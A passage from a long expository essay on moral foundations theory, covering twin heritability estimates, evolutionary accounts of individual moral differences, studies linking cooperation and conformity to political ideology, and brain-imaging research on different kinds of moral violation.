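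The binding results agree with the Australian ones, so chance is a less likely explanation for either. Measurement error also seems not to be the reason for the low genetic estimates, because the German team tried to remove it. The explanation may be that parents and churches succeed in passing on rules about obedience, loyalty and sacred things, while compassion depends more on temperament.

The estimates for single foundations are very imprecise, though. With this many twins, the true heritability of authority could be about 40% even if the estimate is zero. The 76% estimate for care is unusually high for a psychological trait. If it were correct, the two-question care scale used in Australia should have shown a heritability of about 38%, because that scale had a reliability of 0.50 in Haidt's sample. Smith and colleagues found no significant effect, but their study could also easily have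 missed one of that size.

### How could the binding estimate reach 66%?

Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, reached a very different conclusion. In two samples totalling 2,020 participants, they reported strong genetic influence on both groups of foundations, with a heritability of 49% for the individualizing foundations and 66% for the binding ones. They also found a heritability of 40% for a general factor, the tendency to score high on all five.

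Their samples appear to come from the same Australian and German twin projects. If so, the study is a new analysis of largely existing data, and it shouldn't be counted as evidence from a third group of twins that outweighs the other two.

The 66% also refers to the heritability of the binding factor, not of authority scores. Zakharin and Bates used a common pathway model, which estimates a hidden factor behind several scores and divides people's differences in that factor into genetic and environmental parts. Errors in a single scale mostly drop out of the factor, so its heritability can be much higher than that of any one scale. If the binding factor accounted for half of the differences in authority scores, genetic influences on the factor would explain only 33% of those differences.

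This cannot be the whole explanation, because Smith and colleagues had also estimated a binding factor and found no genetic influence on it. Their Australian analysis and the German one each used a few hundred pairs, and combining the samples gives more precise estimates. Including a general factor may also have changed what the binding factor measures. Once the model accounts for people who score high on every foundation, the binding factor is closer to a measure of how much people put loyalty, authority and purity ahead of care and fairness.

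How researchers treat the shared environment could make an even larger difference. They often drop a part of the model if the model fits about as well without it. Suppose a study with as many identical and fraternal pairs as the German one finds correlations of 0.55 for identical pairs and 0.40 for fraternal pairs.

| Model | Genetic | Shared environment | Identical twins' correlation it predicts | Fraternal twins' correlation it predicts |
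|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both influences | 30% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| No shared environment | 61% | 0% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| No genetic influence | 0% | 47% | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Neither simpler model fits significantly worse than the full one. Researchers could therefore report a heritability of 61% or of zero from the same twins, depending on which part they dropped. These invented numbers are close to the actual disagreement over the binding foundations, and this kind of choice may well explain some of it. The concern raised in *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* is greatest for traits with complex relationships between genes and culture, which surely include respect for tradition.

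Larger samples would make the estimates more precise. Estimating a heritability of about 30% to within ten percentage points would take nearly 5,000 pairs of twins, half identical and half fraternal. But a larger sample would not correct a false assumption about the twins' environments. Methods that compare the DNA of many unrelated people avoid that assumption, although they have other problems, such as the difficulty of separating the effects of genes from those of the social groups in which the genes are common.

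### Is the general factor a moral trait?

The general factor, with its 40% heritability, may partly reflect acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes. Zakharin and Bates had called a similar factor "general/acquiescence" in *Remapping the foundations of morality*. Haidt's finding that people's ratings of all the relevance questions rise and fall together points to the same problem. If this habit is partly genetic, twin studies will find a heritable "moral" factor even if the habit has little to do with morality. The 40% estimate therefore does not establish that some people are born more moral, or at least more moralistic, than others.

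Ratings by acquaintances could help to separate twins' moral foundations from their habits in filling in forms, because acquaintances would not share those habits. In *Basic value orientations and moral foundations*, Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) compared moral foundations with personal values in 924 participants. They collected both self-ratings and ratings by acquaintances, but their twin analysis of 555 pairs used only self-ratings.

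The best-fitting model of the MFQ in *Remapping the foundations of morality* splits the three binding foundations into five: purity, sanctity, hierarchy, loyalty to one's clan and loyalty to one's country. Genes might influence a person's disgust at contamination much more than their pride in their country. If so, a twin study that combines them would report an average that is inaccurate for both.

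### Moral dilemmas and utilitarian attitudes

Other measures of morality have given clearer signs of genetic influence. Smith and Hatemi also gave twins moral dilemmas of the kind psychologists use to study conflicts between emotion and deliberate reasoning, such as whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others. They found "consistent and significant evidence of heritability".

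Haidt had argued that it would be surprising if genes had no influence on moral foundations, because nearly every aspect of personality, including compassion, is heritable to some degree. The results for dilemmas support his expectation that moral differences are partly genetic, as well as Smith and Hatemi's view that the MFQ may be a poor way to find those differences. But the dilemmas do not measure the five foundations. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five might do so out of compassion, respect for a rule or simple reluctance to act.

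Timothy Bates later studied utilitarian attitudes, which favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports a heritability of 58% for impartial beneficence, the desire to promote everyone's well-being equally, and 42% for instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. The genetic influences on the two were largely separate, and growing up in the same household seemed to have little effect on either.

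Impartial beneficence resembles the care foundation, so this result fits the German estimate for care reasonably well. However, care includes special concern for one's own children, which impartial beneficence excludes. Bates studied Australian twins and acknowledges that the results may not apply elsewhere.

Twin research on sensitivity to injustice, which is closer to the fairness foundation, has produced lower heritabilities, of 21 to 33%. The researchers found genetic links among the forms of sensitivity that concern other people, but no significant genetic link between these and sensitivity to being treated unfairly oneself. The fairness foundation covers both kinds of reaction, so genes that make people resent unfair treatment of themselves may have little effect on whether they object to unfair treatment of others.

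### Authoritarianism as a check on the authority results

Two traits studied in political psychology overlap with the binding foundations. Right-wing authoritarianism combines submission to established authorities with support for tradition and for punishing those who defy it. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. *Right-wing authoritarianism appears to have a genetic foundation* (Dolan, 2024) describes research that linked both traits to genetic influences and suggested that these influences were not just the ones that affect personality in general.

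The MFQ's authority questions measure something much closer to authoritarianism than to social dominance. If authoritarianism is partly heritable, it is hard to believe that the authority foundation has a heritability of exactly zero, and the German estimate was probably too low by chance. But this doesn't show that the 66% estimate for the binding foundations is right, because families seem to influence authoritarianism too.

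Kandler, Jana Instinske and Edward Bell studied authoritarianism and preferences for dominance in German families, including 1,198 complete pairs of twins, along with parents and other siblings. PsyPost's *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently* reports that the family environment affected the two traits differently. The researchers used short questionnaires and had to assume that genetic and environmental differences were equally large in both generations, which is doubtful for parents and children who grew up with different norms.

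Their participants ranged from adolescents to adults, and age could explain some of the disagreement between twin studies. Teenagers who live at home hear their parents' opinions and may repeat them on a questionnaire. Adults choose their own friends, churches and news, and may choose ones that suit their temperament. The shared-environment estimate for authority could therefore be high among young twins and much lower among the same twins at forty. Hufer and colleagues note that most twin analyses of political orientation have not compared age groups.

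## If the foundations are adaptations, why do people differ in them?

Both sides of the dispute over the Australian twins expected evolved moral foundations to be heritable. Smith and colleagues treated heritability as a test of whether the foundations are innate, while Haidt expected it because nearly every human trait is partly heritable. Haidt's reason is a good one, but it applies equally to traits that are not adaptations. Finding that a trait is heritable doesn't show that it is an adaptation, nor would a lack of heritability show that it didn't evolve.

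### Inherited but not heritable

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, point out that leg number has a heritability of about zero, because nearly everyone is born with two legs. The same is true of having an immune system or the capacity for language, although all three traits are adaptations that depend on genes. Reading ability, by contrast, is substantially heritable in twin studies, but it can hardly be an adaptation, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and until recently most people never learned to read.

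Tooby and Cosmides think natural selection itself produces this mismatch, because it tends to use up the heritable differences it needs to work. A gene variant that helps its carriers reproduce becomes more common until everyone has it. If a gene has two versions and p is the share of one of them, the variation it contributes is proportional to p(1 − p). This variation is greatest when the two versions are equally common, and it has fallen by 96% from that peak by the time the better version reaches 99%.

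Sexual reproduction also pushes complex adaptations towards uniformity, because they depend on many genes that work together. Suppose a population had two equally common versions of a ten-gene mechanism, and each version worked only with all ten of its own genes. Reproduction shuffles genes, so once they were fully mixed, a random set of ten would belong entirely to one version only one time in 512. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that people are very unlikely to differ in the basic design of a complex mechanism, though they can differ in its settings. Everyone has a stomach, but stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity. Similarly, everyone might have the same mechanism for aggression while some people inherit a "shorter fuse".

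This became a standard principle of evolutionary psychology. The philosopher David Buller quotes the psychologist David Buss, who wrote in 1995 that people are unlikely to differ in whether they have a complex mechanism at all, even when the differences between them are heritable. For moral foundations theory, this implies that every healthy person has an authority foundation, but some people's may react to slighter signs of disrespect. A twin study could detect these differences in sensitivity but not the mechanism everyone shares. The conflicting estimates for the binding foundations are therefore almost irrelevant to whether those foundations evolved.

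The argument is convincing about basic design. Tooby and Cosmides also write that highly heritable traits will generally not be adaptations, but this claim is easy to misapply. If the German heritability estimate of 76% for care is right, it suggests that natural selection has not fixed how compassionate people are, but compassion could still have an evolved function.

Even a perfect twin study of MFQ scores would estimate the heritability of the foundations only indirectly because, as Haidt agreed, many of the items measure attitudes that people build on top of the foundations.

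### Why does selection leave any differences?

Even if selection uses up heritable variation, much of it remains, partly because mutation keeps adding more. Suppose mutation turns one copy of a gene in 100,000 into a slightly harmful version each generation, and each harmful copy reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 1%. The harmful version settles at the level where mutation adds as many copies as selection removes, which is about 0.00001/0.01, or one copy in 1,000. If a thousand such genes affect a trait, the average person carries about two harmful copies.

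One possible explanation is mutation-selection balance, in which new harmful mutations replace those that selection removes. It predicts that the variants responsible for differences in a trait are mostly rare, and that people towards one end of the trait's range tend to have fewer children. It could explain why a few people feel almost no compassion. It is less convincing as an explanation of differences in respect for authority, because neither obedient nor rebellious people seem to have anything wrong with them.

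Tooby and Cosmides suspected that much of the heritable variation in personality is a side effect of disease. Parasites adapt to the proteins that are most common in their hosts, so people with rare proteins are harder to infect, and selection keeps many protein variants in the population. They compared people to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. People can live in much the same way in all three, but termites can eat only the wooden one. Differences in body chemistry might slightly alter temperament, and some moral differences would then be side effects that never served any moral purpose.

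### Traits that pay only while they are rare

Rare proteins are an example of frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's success depends on how common it is. This kind of selection can also maintain different ways of behaving. In the standard model, "hawks" fight over food until they win or get hurt, while "doves" share with each other and retreat from hawks. Suppose the food is worth 4 and an injury costs 10. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 10, an average of −3. A hawk that meets a dove gets all 4 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get 2 each. If h is the share of hawks,

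a hawk's average gain = 4(1 − h) − 3h

a dove's average gain = 2(1 − h)

| Share of hawks | Hawk's average gain | Dove's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | −0.9 | 0.6 |

Rare hawks do well because they mostly meet doves. As hawks spread, they meet and injure one another more often, and the population settles at 40% hawks. Something similar might happen with fairness. A cheat in a trusting community finds plenty of victims, but people become more careful as cheats multiply, so a weak sense of fairness could persist in a minority.

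The model determines how much hawkish behaviour there is, but not which animals engage in it. The balance is the same whether 40% of the animals always fight or every animal fights 40% of the time, and in the second case the animals have no lasting differences. Tooby and Cosmides add that it makes no difference to natural selection whether a gene or an environmental cue triggers a strategy. They think a cue usually works better, because an animal can then fight when it is strong and retreat when it is weak.

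They also doubt that a whole alternative personality could depend on its own set of genes, because reproduction would break up the set. A single gene could switch people between two strategies, but large genetic studies have generally linked personality traits to very many DNA variants, each with a tiny effect. This makes an inherited switch between cooperators and cheats unlikely, but it does not explain why the many small differences persist. If frequency dependence maintains them, people with an unusual moral outlook should do better where fewer others share it.

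### Different conditions, different settings

Selection may also favour different traits in different places. If obedience helped people raise more children in regions with constant war but not in peaceful ones, migration between them could maintain variation in obedience.

Changes over time are less effective at preserving differences. Suppose generations of war and peace alternated, and obedient people left 20% more children than others in war and 20% fewer in peace. Their numbers relative to everyone else would fall by 4% every two generations, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96, and they would eventually disappear.

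If selection varied by place, the relevant gene variants should be more common where past conditions favoured them. Tooby and Cosmides cite estimates that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, which makes large inborn differences between peoples unlikely. But an average over all genes can hide strong local selection on a few of them, as happened with adults' ability to digest milk.

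Lasting differences between people may not require genetic differences. For example, a female ant's diet can determine whether she becomes a worker or a queen. Tooby and Cosmides argue that most adaptive differences within a species arise from a shared mechanism that adjusts to circumstances, a process biologists often call calibration. A child surrounded by hostile neighbours might become more loyal to the group. According to the parasite-stress hypothesis, a child surrounded by infectious disease might become stricter about purity.

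Calibration predicts that people's moral concerns match the conditions they grew up in, and that children who move young come to resemble their new neighbours. The large influence of shared environment on authority scores among the German twins fits this prediction, but ordinary teaching would have the same effect. Studying children whose surroundings and lessons conflict, such as those of pacifist families in a violent region, could separate the two explanations. If calibration matters, these children should be more concerned with loyalty than their parents taught them to be.

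A mechanism that everyone shares can still produce heritable differences. If the mechanism makes physically stronger people more aggressive, and strength is partly genetic, then aggression will be partly heritable too. Twin studies cannot separate this explanation from the others, because they estimate how much of the variation is genetic but don't show why it persists. Calibration and mutation seem the most plausible explanations for differences in the moral foundations, since neither requires people to come in distinct moral types.

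### Cooperation and conformity

Tooby and Cosmides suggest two signs that a personality difference is an evolved strategy: several traits vary together, and the combination makes adaptive sense, as it would if large, strong people were also more aggressive. The binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) show the first sign, since people's scores on them tend to rise and fall together. Whether the combination makes adaptive sense depends on what function it serves.

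The University of Auckland's *Modern political differences linked to human evolution* (2020) describes one answer, from Scott Claessens, Quentin Atkinson and colleagues. They argue that political views vary along two dimensions because group life involves two tensions. The tension between cooperation and competition leads to disagreement about inequality, taxes and welfare. The tension between group control and individual autonomy leads to disagreement about matters such as traditional family values and criminal justice. In their view, both arose after the human line split from other apes, as human groups became more egalitarian and conformist.

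The theory predicts that people who cooperate more will score lower on social dominance orientation, and people who conform more will score higher on right-wing authoritarianism. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (Claessens, Sibley and colleagues, 2023) tested these predictions with New Zealanders who played games for real money. In the first study, 991 people played eight games in which they could share money, contribute to a common pot or pay to punish others.

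The results supported the prediction about cooperation. People one standard deviation higher in social dominance orientation were about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in cooperation. More cooperative people also tended to favour redistribution, welfare payments and sacrifices for the environment. These links were modest, but impressive for anonymous games with no mention of politics.

The prediction about conformity did much worse. Claessens and colleagues expected authoritarians to punish more, but found no relationship. They suggest that authoritarians may want institutions to do the punishing, or that people may punish in these games to get ahead of others. The second explanation fits the unexpected finding that people high in social dominance orientation punished slightly more.

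They therefore tried different measures with 609 of the same people. In one task, participants placed 30 balls in two buckets. Each ball earned one point in the first bucket and two in the second, but the stated rule was to use the first. Nobody gave a reason for the rule or penalized anyone for breaking it. Most people either always followed it or always broke it, and authoritarianism did not predict which.

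Any link between conformity and authoritarianism in these experiments must therefore come from the one remaining task. Participants estimated how many animals were in a picture, saw someone else's estimate, and could then change their own. This is a questionable measure of conformity because the researchers paid for accuracy and always showed participants an estimate in the direction of the right answer, so a person who moved towards it may have just been sensible.

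*We find the Dual Foundations of Political Ideology*, a University of Auckland thesis, uses anthropological records to argue that people in all human groups face both dilemmas. They probably do, since every group has to divide things up and coordinate what its members do. But people everywhere could disagree about these problems without evolved leanings. The theory is also better at explaining why politics might have two dimensions than why people end up at different points on them. Claessens and colleagues attribute those differences to a mixture of biological predispositions and local conditions, which is compatible with nearly every account above.

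### A theory of rival coalitions

Sinn and Hayes (2017), in *Replacing the Moral Foundations*, think the labels "individualizing" and "binding" misdescribe what divides liberals from conservatives. In their view, the binding foundations reflect an authoritarian motive, while care and fairness reflect a universalizing motive, which extends concern widely. They trace both motives to conflict between coalitions among human ancestors. In an interview with Salon (2016), they objected that moral foundations theory treats the political divide as a difference between cultures.

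Sinn later described three strategies, each a gamble with its own benefits and drawbacks. The authoritarian strategy is to seek safety in a united group, the exploiting strategy is to try to dominate other people, and the universalizing strategy is to resist domination and cooperate more broadly. The exploiting strategy corresponds to social dominance orientation.

Both theories fit the usual two-factor pattern in MFQ answers. Claessens and colleagues would link the individualizing foundations to cooperation and the binding foundations to conformity. Sinn and Hayes would expect the binding foundations to correlate with hostility to outsiders, though people can be attached to their own group without being hostile to others. The MFQ has no items about dominating other groups, so it cannot show whether a wish to dominate is a separate motive or just the opposite of care and fairness.

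Two clusters of answers would not show that there are only two mechanisms, either. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so a factor analysis of limb measurements would produce a single "size" factor even though arms and legs are different. A mechanism that worked identically in everyone would not appear at all, because factor analysis detects only differences between people.

A mathematical model gives a better reason to doubt that all five foundations are necessary. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico treat each foundation as a change in how players value the outcomes of a game with two players and two choices. A caring player, for example, might count part of the other player's gain as her own. In their model the five foundations are distinct and evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that rare players with other preferences cannot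 displace them. But a smaller set of foundations is enough to describe every stable preference. The model therefore shows that evolution could have kept all five, but not that all five were necessary. The game is also simple and leaves out many problems of real social life.

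## Do different moral violations engage different brain systems?

Brain imaging can compare one person's responses to several kinds of moral violation, so unlike factor analysis, it might reveal separate moral mechanisms even if they work alike in everyone. Researchers have found that violations of different foundations produce different brain activity, but it is much less clear that the foundations are the reason, because stories about incest, fraud and assault also differ in many other ways.

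### What the theory predicts

The theory's proponents reject the idea that each foundation has a fixed place in the brain. Graham and colleagues write that foundations are not "spots in the brain". If each foundation were a module in Fodor's strict sense, it would probably have such a place. Violations of purity would activate one region and violations of loyalty another, and damage to the purity region would leave loyalty intact.

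On the looser reading, a foundation is a specialized mechanism whose parts could lie anywhere in the brain. This predicts only that brain activity will differ somehow between the foundations. Nearly every theory predicts that, because people have to understand a story about incest before they can judge it, and understanding a different kind of story would produce different activity. Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, say that finding separate patterns of activity would support the theory but that failing to find them would not count against it. But if finding them would support the theory, failing to find them must count against it at least a little.

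A more useful prediction, between these two, is that very different violations of the same foundation, such as a poisoning and an insult, should produce similar brain activity. That activity should also differ from the response to non-moral events that are just as unpleasant, strange or vivid.

### What a brain scanner measures

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in blood, which rises for several seconds after neurons in an area become more active. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, usually a few millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Two mechanisms whose neurons are mixed together could therefore look like one in a scan.

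Older analyses of the scans compare a region's average activation during different kinds of stories. Newer methods compare patterns of activation across voxels. Suppose four voxels respond to harm with strengths of 3, 1, 3 and 1, and to purity with strengths of 1, 3, 1 and 3. The average is 2 in both cases, but the patterns are opposite. In decoding, researchers train an algorithm to recognize such patterns in some of the scans and then test it on the rest. Decoding is more sensitive than averaging, but it can pick up any consistent difference between two sets of stories, including differences that have nothing to do with morality.

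Neither method shows what people were thinking or feeling. Researchers often link the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, to disgust, but it also responds to pain, fear and much else. If it were active in 80% of experiments that involve disgust and 40% of those that don't, seeing insula activity would raise a 50% probability of disgust to only 67%. Khoudary and colleagues found more insula activity when people read about breaches of social norms than about most moral violations, including violations of purity. If insula activity simply meant disgust, this would mean that people were more disgusted by breaches of social norms than by violations of purity.

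### Harm, dishonesty and disgust

In *Is Morality Unified?*, Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2011) scanned 38 adults as they read stories about physical harm, dishonesty, disgusting sexual acts or morally neutral events, with 14 stories of each kind. Participants judged each act "wrong" or "not wrong". The main analysis compared brain activity during the stories each person judged wrong with activity during the neutral ones.

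| Kind of violation | Some of the regions that were more active | What researchers usually link them to |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Supplementary motor area, inferior parietal lobule | Understanding and imagining actions |
| Dishonesty | Temporoparietal junction, posterior cingulate cortex | Thinking about other people's beliefs |
| Sexual disgust | Amygdala, temporal pole, part of the left insula | Emotion |

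Only one area, smaller than a cubic centimetre, responded more strongly to all three kinds of violation than to neutral stories. It also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that participants judged not wrong, so it does not seem to be a centre for moral condemnation. Parkinson and colleagues found no significant difference in brain activity between "wrong" and "not wrong" judgments within any kind of story, though they say the experiment lacked the power to detect a subtle one. They conclude that the differences in activity came mainly from what the stories were about. A reader has to imagine a punch to understand a story about one, whether or not it was justified.

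This is good evidence against a single moral centre in the brain. *Are moral judgments unified?* (2014) extends the argument, concluding that moral judgments share no distinctive content, feeling or function either. Young and Dungan (2012) give their answer in their title, *Where in the brain is morality? Everywhere and maybe nowhere*. These conclusions fit the theory's claim that morality has several roots. They fit less well with the claim that some mechanisms evolved specifically for morality, because the regions in the table also serve many non-moral functions.

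The choice of stories also made the categories look more separate than they are in daily life. Parkinson and colleagues kept a harmful story only if at least 80% of pilot participants called it harmful and no more than 20% called it dishonest or disgusting. This helped them compare distinct categories, but it excluded acts that are both harmful and dishonest, such as poisoning a business partner to hide a fraud.

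### Does intent matter less for purity?

Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017), at Boston College and MIT, focused on harm and purity in *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations*. They used brain scans of 39 adults, 14 of whom had autism, and found no difference between the groups in their main analysis. Participants read 12 stories in each of five categories: physical harm, psychological harm, incest, contact with possible sources of disease (such as drinking human blood), and neutral events. Each moral story ended by revealing whether the person had acted knowingly. For example, someone who had slept with a sibling might not have known they were related.

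In *When minds matter for moral judgment*, Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues (2015) had already analysed part of the same data. They looked at the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about what others believe or intend. This area responded more to harm than to impurity. Its pattern of activity also differed between intentional and accidental harm, but not between intentional and accidental impurity.

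Dungan and Young (2019) report that intent consistently affects judgments of harm more than judgments of purity, even across eight small-scale societies. The theory can explain this well, because germs are dangerous whatever anyone intended, so information about intent would add little to a mechanism that evolved to avoid them.

But the difference may also depend on how serious the acts seem. Participants in Wasserman and colleagues' experiment rated wrongness from 1 to 4. The last column below shows the drop in each rating as a fraction of the largest possible drop.

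| Violation | Wrongness if intentional | Wrongness if accidental | Drop | Share of the largest possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3.67 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 74% |
| Psychological harm | 3.17 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 67% |
| Incest | 3.50 | 1.93 | 1.57 | 63% |
| Disease-related acts | 2.39 | 1.47 | 0.92 | 66% |

Intent made the least difference to disease-related acts, but participants did not think even deliberate ones were very wrong, so the ratings had less room to fall. Intent mattered slightly more for incest than for psychological harm. As a share of the possible drop, the effect of intent was fairly similar across the four kinds of act. This suggests that severity accounts for part of the gap between harm and purity in this experiment. It doesn't explain why the brain patterns differed, and studies with other stories may not have the same problem.

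Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, offer another explanation. They argue that people consider a wrongdoer's intentions when the benefits, such as a more accurate judgment or better cooperation later, outweigh the effort and social risk. For example, people give more weight to signs that an act was an accident when the wrongdoer is a relative than when the wrongdoer is a stranger. If they are right, people should sometimes ignore intent in cases of harm and consider it carefully in cases of impurity. Researchers could test this by describing the same impure act and changing only who committed it.

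### One kind of harm, several kinds of impurity

Wasserman and colleagues also measured how similar brain activity patterns were across stories. The patterns for harm stories were most alike in the precuneus, near the back of the brain's midline, and those for purity stories were most alike in the left inferior frontal gyrus, near the left temple.

Physical and psychological harm produced similar patterns in the same part of the precuneus, although poisoning and insulting someone are very different acts. A care foundation predicts this kind of similarity, but the result is weaker support for one because the precuneus also appeared in several comparisons that involved purity. Wasserman and colleagues suggest that the precuneus may help people combine information about who did what and where, which would make it useful for understanding almost any violation.

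Purity was less unified. Brain responses to incest stories resembled one another mainly in one set of regions, and responses to disease-related stories did so mainly in another, though responses to the two kinds of story also resembled each other in the left inferior frontal gyrus. This fits the evidence that "purity" combines several concerns.

### Testing all the foundations at once

Khoudary and colleagues scanned 27 adults in North Carolina. Participants read 120 one-sentence descriptions of violations, each beginning "You see", and had six seconds to rate how wrong each one was. The descriptions covered the five foundations and liberty, with care divided into physical and emotional harm. Breaches of social norms served as a control.

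The researchers used a method that divides brain activity into statistically independent components. They found two, whereas one for each foundation would have supported the theory most strongly. Purity differed from the other foundations on the first component, while loyalty, fairness and physical harm differed from one another on the second. Authority, emotional harm and liberty had no distinct signature. The method always produces independent components, so their independence is not itself evidence of separate mechanisms.

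The scans did not show a significant division between the usual individualizing and binding foundations (p = 0.138; values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). When Khoudary and colleagues left authority out of the binding group, the division became significant (p = 0.019). But they decided to try this after seeing earlier results from the same scans, so the second result is less convincing than it looks. The study also had few participants, so their doubts about whether authority belongs in the binding group need confirmation from new data.

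A larger study suggested the opposite. Hopp, Sinnott-Armstrong, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, scanned 64 adults during a similar task. Judging violations of any foundation activated regions that people use to think about other minds, but each foundation also had its own pattern of activity distributed across the brain. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, an algorithm could reliably identify which foundation a person was judging. Weber said he was surprised by how well the scans showed the division between individualizing and binding foundations.

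Hopp and colleagues' study is better evidence than Khoudary and colleagues' because it had more than twice as many participants. However, "reliably" may only mean more often than chance would predict. Random guessing among six foundations would be right about 17% of the time, so an algorithm that was right 40% of the time could be reliably better than chance. Dolan's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023) notes that most of the participants were young adults from the university's community, so they probably had fairly similar moral educations.

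These studies are also less independent than they look. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote the 2011, 2022 and 2023 studies, and the two studies of harm and purity share researchers and participants.

### What else differs between the stories?

An algorithm might be able to identify purity stories because they are stranger or more emotional than the others. Wasserman and colleagues provide the best evidence on this because they had separate groups of people rate features of the 48 moral stories.

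| Feature | Physical harm | Psychological harm | Incest | Disease-related acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weirdness | 4.35 | 4.25 | 5.78 | 5.20 |
| Disgust | 2.42 | 1.85 | 3.34 | 3.69 |
| Harm to others | 6.29 | 4.89 | 4.51 | 2.83 |
| Harm to oneself | 4.22 | 3.99 | 5.47 | 5.71 |

Using only the ratings, an algorithm correctly sorted 47 of the 48 stories into harm and purity. A brain region that responded to weirdness, disgust or the presence of a victim could therefore appear to distinguish the two foundations.

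The researchers then checked which ratings helped to explain the brain patterns. Disgust did so in the left inferior frontal gyrus, where the purity stories were most alike. Weirdness had no clear effect there or in the precuneus, which counts against the idea that purity is just strangeness, but the ratings overlapped too much for this to be conclusive. The researchers also tested whether single ratings explained anything beyond the division into harm and purity. It would be more informative to test whether harm and purity still differed after accounting for all the ratings together.

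Other studies have similar problems. Parkinson and colleagues matched their stories for length and grammatical complexity, but the disgusting ones were more emotional and probably easier to picture. In Khoudary and colleagues' experiment, participants rated purity violations the most wrong, at an average of about 3.1 out of 4, compared with about 2.2 for loyalty and 2.3 for authority. Severity may partly explain why purity stood out, but it can't explain everything, since loyalty had a distinct signature and authority did not, even though participants rated them almost equally wrong.

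*Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* describes a more direct test, which compared morally disgusting stories with equally disgusting non-moral ones. The moral element was associated with little unique brain activity. These analyses were exploratory, and failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Still, they suggest that much of what looks like a response to impurity is ordinary disgust.

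*The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger sample by pooling scans of 152 adults from four studies in more than one country. All four studies used the same written vignettes, so if the purity vignettes happen to be unusually vivid, adding participants won't correct for that. Two of the studies also used photographs. Researchers could train an algorithm on brain responses to the vignettes and test it on responses to the photographs, which would at least rule out explanations that depend on the wording.

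A preprint by some of the same researchers, *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations of moral wrongness*, claims that a single pattern of brain activity predicts how wrong people judge an act to be. If this holds up, the foundations could still have separate patterns, because one pattern could reflect how wrong an act seems while others reflect what kind of act it is.

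### Does each kind of violation have its own emotion?

In a 2015 review, Daryl Cameron, Kristen Lindquist and Kurt Gray found no exclusive link between any kind of moral violation and a particular emotion. If they are right, signs of disgust in the brain don't by themselves show that the purity foundation is at work.

In Wasserman and colleagues' ratings, purity stories were also the most disgusting, but physical harm was somewhat disgusting too. Khoudary and colleagues found that activity in part of the left amygdala was strongest for purity and harm violations, and they attribute this to how emotional both kinds are.

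A defender of the theory can reply that it only requires each foundation to have a typical emotion, and that purity violations do tend to cause more disgust. That is a fair defence, but it weakens the brain evidence. If violations of several foundations can arouse disgust, researchers cannot infer from a disgust response that a person is judging purity or that purity has its own mechanism.

### Reading has a place in the brain too

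If better-controlled studies found a distinct pattern for every foundation, this would support the claim that adults have several kinds of moral concern, but it would not show that any of them is inborn. Literate adults recognize written words using much the same small area on the underside of the left hemisphere, whatever script they read. Reading is not an adaptation, so the area's consistent location must come from how learning uses the brain people already have.

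Khoudary and colleagues accept this limit. They point out that their method might also find different brain activity for different models of car, so their results cannot support claims about genes or evolution. UC Santa Barbara's article compares decoding moral foundations with telling from brain activity whether someone is looking at a face or a house. The method works for both faces and houses, although people may have evolved to recognize faces and are unlikely to have evolved to recognize houses.

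Hopp and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives responded differently to violations of the foundations, but this does not show whether the foundations are innate either. The two groups would respond differently if experience had revised a morality they were born with, or if they had learned different moralities from the start.

If brain damage could weaken either concern for purity or concern for loyalty and leave the other intact, this would show that the two rely on partly separate mechanisms in adults, but not that they were separate at birth. A stroke can destroy someone's ability to read while leaving speech intact, even though reading is learned.

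Imaging could provide better evidence about innateness if researchers scanned babies as they watched different kinds of wrongdoing, such as one puppet hitting another or taking more than its share. If harm and unfairness produced different patterns of brain activity in very young babies, and these matched the patterns in adults from several cultures, learning would be a less likely explanation. The researchers would still have to make the scenes equally surprising, lively and unpleasant, which may be even harder with babies than with adults.

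## Could the foundations be learned rather than inborn?

Adults' brains may respond differently to harm and impurity only because people have learned to treat them differently. But a learning account is a serious alternative to an inborn first draft only if it explains how children could learn moralities that share so many themes. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several explanations, which all assume that babies start with something inborn but differ mostly in what that is.

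### Morality as a by-product

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, argues that morality is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. He compares it to two animal tricks. Pigeons can learn to play a toy piano for rewards, although nothing in a pigeon evolved for music. Circus fleas seem to play catch because the trainer coats the ball in a chemical that they instinctively push away. Prinz thinks morality relies both on a general ability to learn, as in the pigeon, and on specialized instincts put to a new use, as in the flea.

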